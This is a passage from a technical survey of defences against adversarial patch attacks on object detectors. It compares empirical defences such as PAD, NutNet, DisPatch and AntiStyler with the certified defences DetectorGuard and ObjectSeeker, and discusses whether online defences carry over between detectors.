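| None | 28.2 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| LGS | 96.0 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| PAD | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

All three defences work against blocks of noise in a corner, which hide no one once removed. The defences differ on patches placed on people. PAD is claimed to beat the next best defence by more than 10 points on average under naturalistic patches, and here it does so by 13. It located between 31% and 81% of those patches, depending on the design, so its assumptions hold better for some designs than for others.

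### NutNet: patches that a small network can't rebuild

NutNet, by Lin and colleagues, is an autoencoder trained to rebuild ordinary pieces of photographs, on the assumption that it will rebuild pieces of a patch badly. It has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's segmenter.

A patch usually fills only a small part of the image, so an autoencoder that processed the whole image at once would receive mostly normal content. NutNet therefore cuts an image of 416 by 416 pixels into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, so that some blocks consist almost entirely of patch, and rebuilds each block separately. Lin and colleagues chose this block size because the smallest effective patches in existing attacks were about a thirtieth of the image height. A different size may suit other attacks better. On YOLOv3, blocks 26 or 52 pixels wide worked slightly better against large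 patches placed away from the object.

#### Teaching the network to fail

Training on clean images alone doesn't work, because the autoencoder learns to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore paste blocks of random noise, stretched and scaled into different patterns, onto clean images. They train the network to rebuild clean images correctly but to answer noisy ones with more noise:

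$$\min\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(x,E(x)\big)+\big|\mu\big(E(H(x,t))\big)\big|+\mathrm{Dist}\big(\sigma^2(E(H(x,t))),\,1\big)$$

- $x$ is a clean image and $E$ the autoencoder.
- $t$ is the random noise, and $H$ pastes it onto the image.
- $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the difference between its two inputs.
- $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the output, which should be 0 and 1. The bars around $\mu$ express the stated aim of a zero mean.

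NutNet never trains on an adversarial patch, but it does learn from noise as well as clean photographs. The noise stands in for patches, as the textures do in the filter by Pathak and colleagues. Lin and colleagues replaced their usual Gaussian noise with uniform noise and got comparable results, which suggests that the exact kind of noise matters little.

#### Two masks

At inference time, NutNet compares each block with its rebuilt version and makes two masks. A coarse mask $m_1$ marks whole blocks whose average error exceeds a threshold $\kappa_1$, and a fine mask $m_2$ marks single pixels whose error exceeds a threshold $\kappa_2$. NutNet then turns grey only the pixels marked in both, which form the final mask $m=m_1\odot m_2$.

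Each mask makes up for a weakness of the other. The block mask can't follow the outline of a tilted or round patch, and the pixel mask picks out single pixels with a high error, which occur all over a normal photograph. On YOLOv3 under AdvPatch, AP was 83.7 with both masks, 76.3 with the block mask alone and 68.7 with the pixel mask alone.

Setting the thresholds means compromising between defending against two kinds of attack, as these results on YOLOv2 show. For the appearing attack, a low AP is good.

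| $\kappa_1$ | $\kappa_2$ | Clean | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 84.7 | 21.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 45.7 |

With high thresholds, NutNet misses more of each patch. A hiding patch still fails, as expected from the test with randomly masked pixels, but an appearing patch is much more effective. The main results for YOLOv2 match the row for thresholds of 0.12 and 0.2 in the threshold comparison. If Lin and colleagues chose these values from that comparison, they used attacked images for tuning, as AntiStyler's designers did.

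#### What NutNet achieves and misses

Lin and colleagues report that NutNet cut AP under appearing attacks from 80.1 to 2.0 and raised it under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6, averaged over the detectors and patches they tested. AP on clean images fell by 0.4 points.

With NutNet, most of the remaining loss under hiding attacks occurs because the patch area still covers part of the person. Lin and colleagues compared AdvPatch behind NutNet with a plain grey square of the same size, again on YOLOv2. With a patch side of 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, AP was 76.2 with NutNet and 79.8 with the grey square. With a side of 0.4 times the diagonal, AP was 34.4 with NutNet and 33.4 with the grey square, compared with 2.3 for the undefended detector. NutNet therefore removed nearly all of the adversarial effect at both sizes.

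The assumption is less likely to hold for naturalistic patches. A 13-pixel-wide piece of a generated dog may look much like a piece of a real one, and the autoencoder may rebuild it just as well. In the test without added blur or rotation, YOLOv4's AP under a naturalistic patch was 87.7 without a defence and 85.1 with NutNet. The patch did little damage even without a defence, so NutNet had little room to improve the result. NutNet also missed patches in photographs taken in poor light, though Lin and colleagues argue that patches lose most of their effect in such light.

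### DisPatch: redrawing the whole image

Besides hiding part of the object, a grey or black mask can itself be detected as an object. Ma and colleagues found cases of this where PAD had correctly covered an appearing patch in black. Lin and colleagues gained about 4 points of AP by filling NutNet's masks with generated content. DisPatch bases its whole defence on generated content.

DisPatch uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step. This one is an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture from the parts that remain. DisPatch assumes that such a model, trained on clean images, redraws ordinary content nearly as it was but changes a patch substantially.

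An inpainting model needs something to work from and can't redraw the whole picture at once. DisPatch therefore proceeds in two stages:

1. Resize the image to 512 by 512 pixels and lay a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over it. Each cell is 16 pixels wide.
2. Remove the white cells and let the model redraw them from the black ones. Do the same with the black cells, starting again from the original image.
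3. Put together the redrawn cells from both passes. Every pixel in the resulting image $\tilde I$ is new.
4. Measure how far each pixel's colour moved, $D[i,j]=\|I[i,j]-\tilde I[i,j]\|_2$, and smooth the result.
5. Divide the pixels into two groups with k-means, a method that places each value with the nearer of two group averages. Treat the group with the larger changes as the patch.
6. Replace only the pixels in that group with their redrawn versions.

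If $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 for suspect pixels and 0 for the rest, the final image is

$$\hat I=\mathcal{A}\odot\tilde I+(1-\mathcal{A})\odot I$$

The last step is there because the redrawn image is not accurate enough to use on its own. It can lose small objects or distort a person's feet.

K-means needs no fixed threshold, but it always produces two groups, so DisPatch treats some pixels as suspect and replaces them even in a clean image. Ma and colleagues consider this harmless because DisPatch substitutes similar content instead of deleting anything. In attacked images, the mean squared change to pixels outside the patch was 0.0024 for pixel values from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0066 for PAD and 0.0011 for NutNet.

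#### Why a worse picture can be a better defence

Most patches are wider than 16 pixels, so when the model redraws a cell inside a patch, it uses other parts of the same patch and often produces something that still looks like a patch. Ma and colleagues observe that the redrawn patch no longer has an adversarial effect. The attack presumably depends on exact pixel values that the model can't reconstruct from the neighbouring cells.

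Redrawing the image more accurately does not improve the defence. DisPatch runs the diffusion model for only five steps, and the AP of YOLOv3 under AdvPatch was 90.3 with five steps and 90.1 with fifty. Ma and colleagues suspect that a rougher picture makes the patch stand out more. If the model redrew the patch perfectly, step 4 would have nothing to detect. The assumption therefore fails for any patch the model can predict, such as one made of smooth, ordinary-looking content.

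The size of the cells matters more. With 32-pixel cells, AP fell to 88.8, because a cell can cover a small object completely and the model may not redraw it. With 8-pixel cells, AP fell to 74.7, because the remaining pieces of the image were too small to give the model enough context, and a visible checkerboard appeared. Replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a simpler network that also fills in missing parts, lowered mAP by only about a point. The defence therefore seems to depend on redrawing in general rather than on diffusion in particular.

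#### Comparison by type of patch

Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch achieved an average mAP of 89.3 under hiding attacks, up from 68.6 without a defence. For appearing attacks with no specific target class, it lowered the attack success rate from 42.4% to 24.8%, almost the same as NutNet's 25.0%. The table shows the hiding-attack results by type, averaged over YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and includes SAC, a mixed defence, for comparison.

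| Defence | AdvPatch | Naturalistic patch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| SAC | 62.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 |
| Jedi | 81.6 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| NutNet | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| PAD | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| DisPatch | 92.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 |

SAC helped only against AdvPatch, while the four defences built without patches improved on the undefended detectors in every column. NutNet gained 28 points under AdvPatch but only 3 under the naturalistic patch, which is consistent with its assumption. DisPatch lost its lead on AdvTexture, the repeating clothing pattern, possibly because a regular pattern is easier to predict from neighbouring cells, though Ma and colleagues did not test this. DisPatch had an advantage in this comparison because its diffusion model and all three detectors were trained on the same dataset, COCO.

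#### DIFFender

DIFFender (2024) also uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches, but it did poorly when the supplement to *AntiStyler* tested it on COCO. Averaged over three attacks, it raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 20.6 to 23.7 but lowered that of DETR from 31.8 to 27.6. On clean images, it lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 48.9 to 34.0. These tests used the published code, which Zheng and colleagues had found incomplete, so the poor results may be due more to that code than to the method.

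### AntiStyler: removing a random style

AntiStyler borrows from style transfer, a technique that can repaint a photograph of a cat in the manner of a given painting. Style transfer compares images by their features, the responses of a trained network to patterns such as edges and patches of colour. AntiStyler uses the first four convolutional layers of VGG19, a standard image network. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix is

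$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when features $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. If two features have responses of (4, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 5) at three positions on a patch, their entry is 20 + 20 + 20 = 60. On a plain wall, with responses of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), it is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, which is how style is defined in style transfer.

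AntiStyler reports that image regions with patches produce Gram matrices with larger values than regions without them. To avoid tying the defence to one attack, it uses random noise, another kind of image with this property. The defence assumes that a patch resembles random noise in this one respect, even if it doesn't look like noise.

Ordinary style transfer minimises $\alpha\mathcal{L}_C+\beta\mathcal{L}_S$. The content loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ keeps the features close to those of the original photograph, and the style loss $\mathcal{L}_S$ brings the Gram matrices close to those of the painting. AntiStyler takes random noise as the style and moves away from it, which amounts to changing a sign:

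$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_C(X_O,X_C)-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_S(X_O,X_S)$$

where $X_C$ is the incoming image, $X_S$ the noise and $X_O$ the output.

#### From a global style to a local mask

It may seem odd that a measure without any positions can locate a patch. The gradient of the style loss explains it. If $G_S$ is the Gram matrix of the noise and the loss is $\|G-G_S\|^2$, then its gradient with respect to the features at position $k$ is

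$$4\,(G-G_S)\,F_k$$

The matrix in brackets is the same everywhere in the image, but $F_k$ varies by position, so pixels change more where responses are strong. As long as the image has smaller Gram values than the noise, moving it away from the noise weakens those responses.

The complete defence works as follows:

1. Compute the Gram matrices of a random-noise image.
2. Alter the incoming image to move its style away from the noise while preserving its content.
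3. Compare the result with the original and keep the pixels that changed most, using the cut-off chosen for the dataset.
4. Clean up this raw mask. Dilation enlarges the marked areas to close gaps, erosion shrinks them again and removes small fragments, and smoothing followed by a threshold settles the final shape.
5. Mask the marked pixels in the original image and pass it to the detector.

Most of the protection comes from the raw mask. Across three attacks on Faster R-CNN, mAP averaged 20.6 without a defence, 33.6 with the raw mask and 36.3 with the full method. The clean-up helps more on images without patches, where the raw mask lowered mAP from 48.9 to 45.0 and the full method brought it back to 48.8. Dilating the mask without eroding it gave an mAP of only 21.7 under attack, because the enlarged mask covered too much of the picture.

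#### Results and weak points

*AntiStyler* claims in its abstract that it improves mAP under attack by 8 to 15 points without a loss on clean images. The tests on COCO support this, with gains of 15 to 16 points on Faster R-CNN and 9 to 11 on DETR. These tests left out images in which the patch did harm only by covering part of the object, so they measure how well AntiStyler removes an adversarial pattern, not its performance on all patched images.

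The gain depends on the patch. *AntiStyler* reports that mAP rose from 23.9 to 39.5 under square patches and from 22.6 to 30.5 under round ones, but only from 30.3 to 36.5 under patches made to blend into the background. A blended patch probably changes less in step 2 because its responses are closer to those of its surroundings. AntiStyler mostly leaves clean images alone, but what it does wrongly mask tends to be vegetation or brightly patterned fabric.

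A more basic limit is that the method could miss a patch with a very unusual distribution of features if the strengths of those features and the way they occur together in pairs were ordinary. The *AntiStyler* slides justify the method with earlier work showing that matching Gram matrices is a way of matching two distributions of features. That comparison uses a second-order polynomial kernel, so it considers only how strong features are and how they occur together in pairs.

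### Several cues, earlier frames and internal features

APEX, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, combines entropy, texture and gradients. This addresses the weakness of LGS and Jedi, which each rely on one kind of cue. A smooth patch with an unusual texture, for example, could escape a gradient test but not a texture test. The benefit depends on how many cues must flag a region. If one is enough, fewer patches escape, but the defence also masks more leaves and fabrics. An attacker needs to evade only one cue if all of them must agree.

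Another method from 2026 uses spectral decomposition, which breaks an image into simpler component patterns, and covers clothing textures as well as patches. Any such method assumes that an attack shows up in different components from the scene. Zheng and colleagues found that high frequencies do not explain why naturalistic patches are hard to stop, which is a reason not to rely on fine detail alone.

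ADAV compares the detections in the current frame with those in earlier frames, so it needs video and does not work on single photographs. It relies on the attack causing a change over time. If the detector loses a person halfway across a room, the earlier detections show that something is wrong. But if the person enters the camera's view already wearing a working patch, there is no earlier detection to compare with.

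Saliuitl looks for signs of a patch in feature maps, the grids of responses inside a network, instead of in the image's pixels. This gives it an advantage over LGS and Jedi, because a patch that looks ordinary may still produce unusual responses there. But Saliuitl needs access to a network's internal values, which an operator can't supply if their detector only accepts images and returns boxes. Unlike PAD and NutNet, it is therefore not detector-agnostic.

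## What a certificate proves about a detector under patch attack

Every result so far comes from testing a defence against specific patches. If a defence brings AP back to 87 under AdvPatch, a better patch might still push it down to 10. A certificate proves that, for one object in one image, no patch within stated limits can succeed, whatever colours the attacker chooses and however much they know about the defence.

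*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) treats accuracy under a known attack as an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because a stronger attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because no attack within the limits the certificate assumes can push accuracy below it.

The usual measure for detectors is certified recall, the share of labelled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. An object without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof can fail even when no patch would work.

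The two certified defences in the APDE benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are online defences that wrap an existing detector. Both were designed without example patches.

### DetectorGuard: find the object or raise an alarm

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs two networks on every image. One is an ordinary detector, which is accurate but easy to attack. The other is a less accurate but more robust classifier that marks places where there seems to be an object of any kind. If the classifier marks a place where the detector reports nothing, the system raises an alarm.

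The classifier is robust because each of its features depends on very few pixels. It uses BagNet, a network that computes a grid of features, each from a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. A patch affects only the features whose squares it touches. If the patch has side $p$, the squares have side $r$ and neighbouring squares start $s$ pixels apart, the number of affected features in each direction is at most

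$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

Xiang and Mittal used patches of 32 by 32 pixels in 416 by 416 images. The size of their grid implies that $s$ is 8, so the patch affects at most 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the grid's 2,304 features (less than 3%). In an ordinary deep network, a single feature can depend on most of the image, so a small patch can disturb nearly all the features.

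The complete defence works as follows:

1. Compute a score for every class from each feature, and set negative scores to zero.
2. Slide a window of 8 by 8 features over the grid and add up the scores inside it.
3. Give each window's total to every grid position inside the window, and mark the positions where the sum for some object class exceeds a threshold.
4. Erase the marks inside every box that the detector reports.
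5. Raise an alarm if a dense cluster of marks remains. Otherwise, output the detector's boxes.

If the detector reports a box where the classifier has marked nothing, the system keeps the box, so the classifier's many misses do no harm when there is no attack. AP on clean images fell by less than a point.

The proof depends on step 1. Since no score can be negative, the most an attacker can do to a feature is reduce its scores to zero. For each patch position, Xiang and Mittal therefore set every score the patch could reach to zero and check whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. The object is certified if a cluster remains for every position and the system detects the object correctly in the clean image. A real patch leaves at least as many marks as this worst case. Either those marks set off the alarm, or the detector has reported a box that overlaps them and therefore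 covers part of the object.

An overlapping box does not prove that the detector found the object, because the box may have the wrong class or belong to a visible person standing next to the hidden one. A patch could even make the detector draw one huge false box, which would erase all the marks and still count as detecting part of the object under the definition.

### ObjectSeeker: mask one side of the image at a time

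Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, did away with both the extra classifier and the alarm. A patch has no effect once it is covered, but the defender doesn't know where it is. ObjectSeeker therefore covers large parts of the image in turn:

1. Lay 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image at even distances.
2. For each line, mask everything on one side and run the detector on what is left. Then do the same with the other side. This makes 120 masked images.
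3. Run the detector on the full image as well.
4. Discard a box from a masked image if a full-image box of the same class covers more than 60% of it.
5. Group the remaining boxes that overlap almost completely, and draw one box around each group. Report these boxes together with those from the full image.

Without an attack, step 4 removes most of the extra boxes, because the detector has already found the same objects in the full image.

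#### A worked example

Suppose an image is 620 by 620 pixels. The lines are then 20 pixels apart, at 20, 40 and so on up to 600. A person fills the box from 250 to 410 across and from 100 to 500 down. The person holds a patch of 62 by 62 pixels, which is 1% of the image, from 270 to 332 across and from 205 to 267 down. The patch causes the detector to find nobody in the full image.

These are the nearest lines on each side of the patch:

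| Line | Side masked | What is left of the person | Share of the person's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 across | Right | A strip 10 pixels wide | 6% |
| 340 across | Left | A strip 70 pixels wide | 44% |
| 200 down | Below | Head and shoulders | 25% |
| 280 down | Above | The body from the waist down | 55% |

None of the four masked images contains the patch, and the last one still shows more than half of the person. An ordinary detector has a good chance of recognising a person from that much.

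The lines need to be close together. With only three vertical lines, at 155, 310 and 465, the middle one would cut through the patch, and either of the others would leave the patch visible or remove the whole person. Xiang and colleagues found that using more than 30 lines gained almost nothing.

#### Why the attacker can't undo the masking

In the masked image that shows only the part below line 280, the mask covers every pixel the attacker controls. The result is identical to the same masked image without a patch, so the detector returns the same box. Suppose this box fits the visible part of the person exactly, at 160 by 220 pixels.

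The attacker can still try to get that box discarded in step 4 by using the patch, which is visible in the full image, to make the detector report false boxes there. But a false box removes the real box only if it has the class "person" and covers more than 60% of the real box, which is 21,120 pixels of the person. The false box then stays in the output, so the system still reports a person there, with a box that covers at least 33% of the true one. Step 5 can't undo this, because a box drawn around a group is at least as large as any box in the group.

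In general, the reported box covers more than this share of the true box:

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

- $b_m$ is the box found in the masked image and $b_{gt}$ is the true box.
- The bars stand for area, and $b_m\setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ that lies outside the true box.
- $\tau$ is the threshold in step 4, here 0.6.

The subtraction accounts for a false box covering the part of $b_m$ that extends beyond the person. The object is safe from a patch in this position if the share exceeds a chosen threshold $T$. Xiang and colleagues mostly set $T$ to 0, so any box of the right class with less than 60% of its area outside the true box satisfies the proof.

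The reasoning so far applies to a single patch position. The procedure repeats the check for every allowed position and certifies the object only if it finds a suitable box each time.

### The conditions

The proof makes no assumption about what the patch looks like, although its other conditions are stricter. It allows for every combination of pixel values, so it covers naturalistic patches, which evade SAC and are difficult for NutNet, as well as it covers noise.

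Two patches can sit on either side of an object, so no single line separates the object from both. Xiang and colleagues therefore also tried masks in pairs, against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. With both patches far from the object, certified recall was 51.7%, compared with 58.9% for a single patch of 1%. With patches on the object, it was 5.1%, compared with 18.0% for a single patch. They checked only 200 images and one in 2,500 pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, and an unchecked pair might defeat the defence.

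ObjectSeeker runs in the same way whatever the size of the patch, but each certificate is for one size, usually a square covering 1% of the image, and any shape that fits inside that square. Real patches can be larger. In the example, a patch with a side of 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, one of the sizes used to test NutNet, would be 86 pixels wide and cover 1.9% of the image, so the certificate would not apply to it. A patch also takes up more of the image as the camera approaches. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues raise this problem for self-driving cars in their survey of certified defences, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*.

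Both proofs cover only hiding attacks, so neither rules out the false boxes that appearing attacks create. ObjectSeeker may even make appearing attacks easier, because a false box from any of its 121 detector runs can end up in the output. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking every reported box with a second robust classifier, but they call this an empirical defence and offer no proof for it.

**Partial overlap.** With $T$ at 0, a box that covers any part of the object satisfies the certificate, even a box around the whole image. On KITTI, a set of driving photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against distant patches, more than the 80% that Xiang and colleagues had set the detector to find in clean images. The certified figure can be higher because the clean score counts only boxes with an IoU above 0.5, which the certificate doesn't require. On VOC, a collection of everyday photographs,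 averaging certified recall over all values of $T$ lowered it from 58.9% to 34.5% for distant patches and from 18.0% to 4.35% for patches on the object.

Xiang and colleagues also built a variant that certifies an IoU above 0.5. It works because a mask far from an object barely changes the object's box. With YOLOR, a one-stage detector, it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, but only against distant patches. They consider this guarantee much harder to achieve for patches near or on the object.

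### A running system can't tell which objects are certified

Both certification procedures need the clean image (without a patch), the object's true box and the size of the patch. Researchers have all three for a test set, in which somebody has already marked the objects, and they work through every place a patch could go.

An image from a camera in service may already contain a patch, and its objects are unlabelled. The defence can run without labels or knowledge of whether a patch is present, but certification needs both. An operator could run the certification procedure on the live image and treat the reported boxes as correct. However, if the image already contains a patch, the result would apply only to a second patch added to it and would not show whether the first had hidden an object.

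Certified recall is therefore a statistic about a test set. If 18% of test objects have certificates, an operator whose scenes resemble the test images can expect about 18% of objects to be safe from patches of the size the certificates cover, but can't tell whether a particular person in front of the camera is one of them.

### Certified shares by dataset and patch position

The table gives the percentage of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with YOLOR as the detector. Xiang and colleagues ran both defences. A patch counts as far from the object if the gap between them is more than 10% of the image's width and height. It counts as on the object if any part of it lies inside the object's box.

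| Dataset | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker | ObjectSeeker, class also certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| VOC | Close | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| VOC | On the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| COCO | Far | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| COCO | Close | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| COCO | On the object | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| KITTI | Far | 24.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| KITTI | Close | 8.3 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
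| KITTI | On the object | 0.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker certified more objects than DetectorGuard in every row. It can also certify an object's class, which DetectorGuard cannot, and adding this requirement lowers ObjectSeeker's result by at most 3.5 points.

When someone holds a patch in front of their chest, only the "on the object" rows apply, and in those rows at least 78% of objects have no certificate. Xiang and colleagues found the same certified recall for patches on the object as for patches anywhere in the image, so a patch on the object is the worst case.

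Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a patch covering 1% of the image can completely hide many small objects, and no detector can find those. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% on VOC. Both defences did better on larger objects.

The figures also depend on how many objects the detector finds without an attack. Xiang and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold so that it found 80% of objects on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. A lower threshold would increase the number of objects found and certified, but also the number of false alarms.

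DetectorGuard's weak point is its robust classifier. Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, in tests that used a slightly smaller patch and another definition of distance. Certified recall on VOC for distant patches rose only from 24.6% to 28.6%. A better detector adds little because the classifier still fails to mark most objects strongly enough for the proof. ObjectSeeker has no such classifier, so its results depend on how well the detector recognises partly covered objects.

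### Measured scores for the certified defences

Zheng and colleagues also tested both defences empirically, measuring person AP under T-SEA patches. The table shows their results for one and two patches, with two uncertified defences for comparison.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
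| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| LGS | 78.4 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 83.6 |

With one patch, ObjectSeeker ranked eighth of the eleven defences on YOLOv3 and sixth on Faster R-CNN, with DetectorGuard just behind it both times. Adding a second patch lowered the scores of these two defences by at most 0.6 points, compared with between 2.5 and 3.6 points for LGS and NutNet.

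These scores are compatible with the certified shares because an AP of 69 describes performance against one attack, T-SEA, whereas certified recall is a minimum for every attack within the limits. Nobody has proved a minimum for NutNet, although it scored 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3.

AP also undervalues what the two defences guarantee. An alarm counts as a success for DetectorGuard, but it contains no boxes, so it can't raise AP. ObjectSeeker may report one person as several boxes. In the worked example, the detector might find the legs in one masked image, the head in another and the right side of the body in a third. These boxes overlap too little for step 5 to merge them. The box around the legs has an IoU of 0.55 with the true box and counts as a correct detection, but the other two count as false positives.

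Zheng and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker works through all possible patch positions and needs to know the size and number of patches. According to *ObjectSeeker*, that is true of the certification, but the defence itself uses the same 120 masks for a single patch of any size. The number of patches still matters to the defence, because it has to combine masks to remove several patches. There are more than 7,000 ways to pair 120 masks and nearly 300,000 ways to combine three. The benchmark has no results with three patches for either certified defence.

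### Certified training, the offline counterpart

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker do not change the detector's weights. Chiang and colleagues instead trained image classifiers so that a proof about the classifier's own output succeeds. Their training requires choosing a patch size but uses no adversarial patches, so it belongs with the modified loss of Saha and colleagues, among the defences that change a network beforehand without attack examples.

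Their method, interval bound propagation, follows the attacker's possible influence through the network layer by layer. A pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, while a pixel outside it has one known value. Each input to a layer is thus an interval, which one can write as a midpoint $\mu$ and a half-width $\rho$. For a layer that multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the intervals at the output are

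$$\mu_k=W\mu_{k-1}+b,\qquad \rho_k=|W|\,\rho_{k-1}$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a unit computes twice one pixel minus another. If the first pixel is inside the patch and the second has the fixed value 0.3, the result must lie between −0.3 and 1.7. If the next step sets negative values to zero, the interval becomes 0 to 1.7.

At the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no patch in that position can change the answer. The image is certified if this is true for all positions.

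The intervals are usually too wide for a proof, because the method assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once. Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network on the worst-case scores, which pushes it towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. This training makes a proof possible because it reduces an upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause, whereas adversarial training reduces only a lower bound.

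The drawback is that every patch position needs its own pass through the network, and even in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions. To speed up training, Chiang and colleagues try using only a few random positions, or only those that a second network predicts are worst. They still check every position for the final certificate.

In their survey, Xiang and colleagues judge the method too computationally demanding for high-resolution photographs and report that it has poor accuracy on clean images. It is the only one of the survey's 17 certified patch defences, all from October 2022 or earlier, that is based on interval bounds. BagCert, another classifier among the 17, also includes certification in its training, but it relies on small receptive fields like those in DetectorGuard. Only two of the 17, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are for object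 detectors.

Extending interval training to detectors would require much more computation. A 32-by-32-pixel patch has 148,225 possible positions in a 416-by-416-pixel image, and for each position the proof would have to cover the boxes and scores of every object in the scene.

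## Do online defences carry over from one detector to another?

ObjectSeeker can run with any detector that takes an image and returns boxes, and so can most other online defences. Their designers often present this as an advantage over retraining. Lin and colleagues, for example, wanted to test on six detectors, so they compared NutNet mainly with other online defences, which they considered better at generalising. Papers rarely spell out why online defences should generalise better, but the argument seems to be:

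1. The defence doesn't use the detector's weights.
2. Patches made against different detectors share a trait that the defence can recognise.
3. Once the defence has removed the patch, any detector will find the object.

If all three are true, a defence that works with one detector should work with another. The first is a matter of design, which anyone can check by reading the code. The other two are claims about patches and detectors, so testing them requires experiments.

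### Easy to install but not equally effective

NutNet, PAD, LGS, Jedi and AntiStyler are detector-agnostic, so each produces the same edited image whichever detector comes next. If two detectors score differently on the same photographs with the same defence, the difference comes from the detectors.

The effect of an online defence can differ greatly between detectors even when there is no attack. Zheng and colleagues ran NutNet on images without patches, where every pixel it masks is a mistake. These mistakes lowered person AP by 1.1 points for Mask R-CNN, 6.0 points for DDETR and 8.4 points for YOLOv7.

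ObjectSeeker gave a more extreme result in tests by Lin and colleagues. On clean images, it left YOLOv4's AP almost unchanged (95.5 before and 95.4 after) but cut Faster R-CNN's from 96.1 to 41.1. Lin and colleagues suspect that some detectors report many false boxes when a large part of the image is masked. The settings may also have mattered, because in *AntiStyler*'s tests ObjectSeeker lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images by at most 1.4 points. Either way, a defence that needs no access to the detector may still need to be adjusted for it.

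### What patches for different detectors have in common

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, made ten patches for each of 28 fast detectors. Most of the detectors were YOLO models, from YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, and the rest were versions of the transformer RT-DETR. The researchers followed the attack method of Thys and colleagues and trained the patches on photographs from INRIA-Person.

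A standard image network extracted features from each of the 280 patches, and a plot of these features placed similar patches close together. Patches for the same architecture formed clusters, so a patch's features partly reflect the detector it was made for. The colours hardly differed, though. The average red, green and blue values across all patches were 97, 99 and 97 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the averages for patches made for a small YOLOv8 model were within six points of these. In all three channels, unusually many pixels had the lowest or highest possible value.

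A defence that responds to strong contrasts might therefore catch patches for all 28 detectors, while one that has learned particular shapes might miss some clusters. But one attack method produced all the patches, with the same penalty for rough textures, so some of the resemblance probably comes from the method and would disappear if the attacker used another.

The APDE benchmark suggests that online defences can carry over to detectors other than the one their training patches were made for. SAC's published segmenter learned from patches made for Faster R-CNN, while the benchmark attacks each detector with patches made for that detector. If the source of the training patches mattered a great deal, SAC should do best on Faster R-CNN. With SAC running, Faster R-CNN kept 68% of its clean AP under attack, but five of the other ten detectors kept as much or more. Ad-YOLO's training patches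 came from YOLOv2 and retrained versions of it, yet with Ad-YOLO running, six of the other detectors kept a larger share of their clean AP than YOLOv2 did. This evidence is indirect, since some detectors resist patches better to begin with.

Changing the attack method has a much clearer effect than changing the detector. SAC recovered almost none of the lost performance under naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues also repeated their comparison of patch features using patches made for DDETR and Faster R-CNN. For both detectors, the features of non-naturalistic patches were again close to one another, while those of naturalistic patches were further away. The claim that patches share a trait is therefore roughly right for patches from similar methods, but not for patches in general.

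#### Patches that work on several detectors

If a patch made for one detector also fools another, the two detectors share a weakness. But this transfer is weak evidence that patches made for the two detectors look alike, and a defence that searches for patches by appearance can carry over only if they do.

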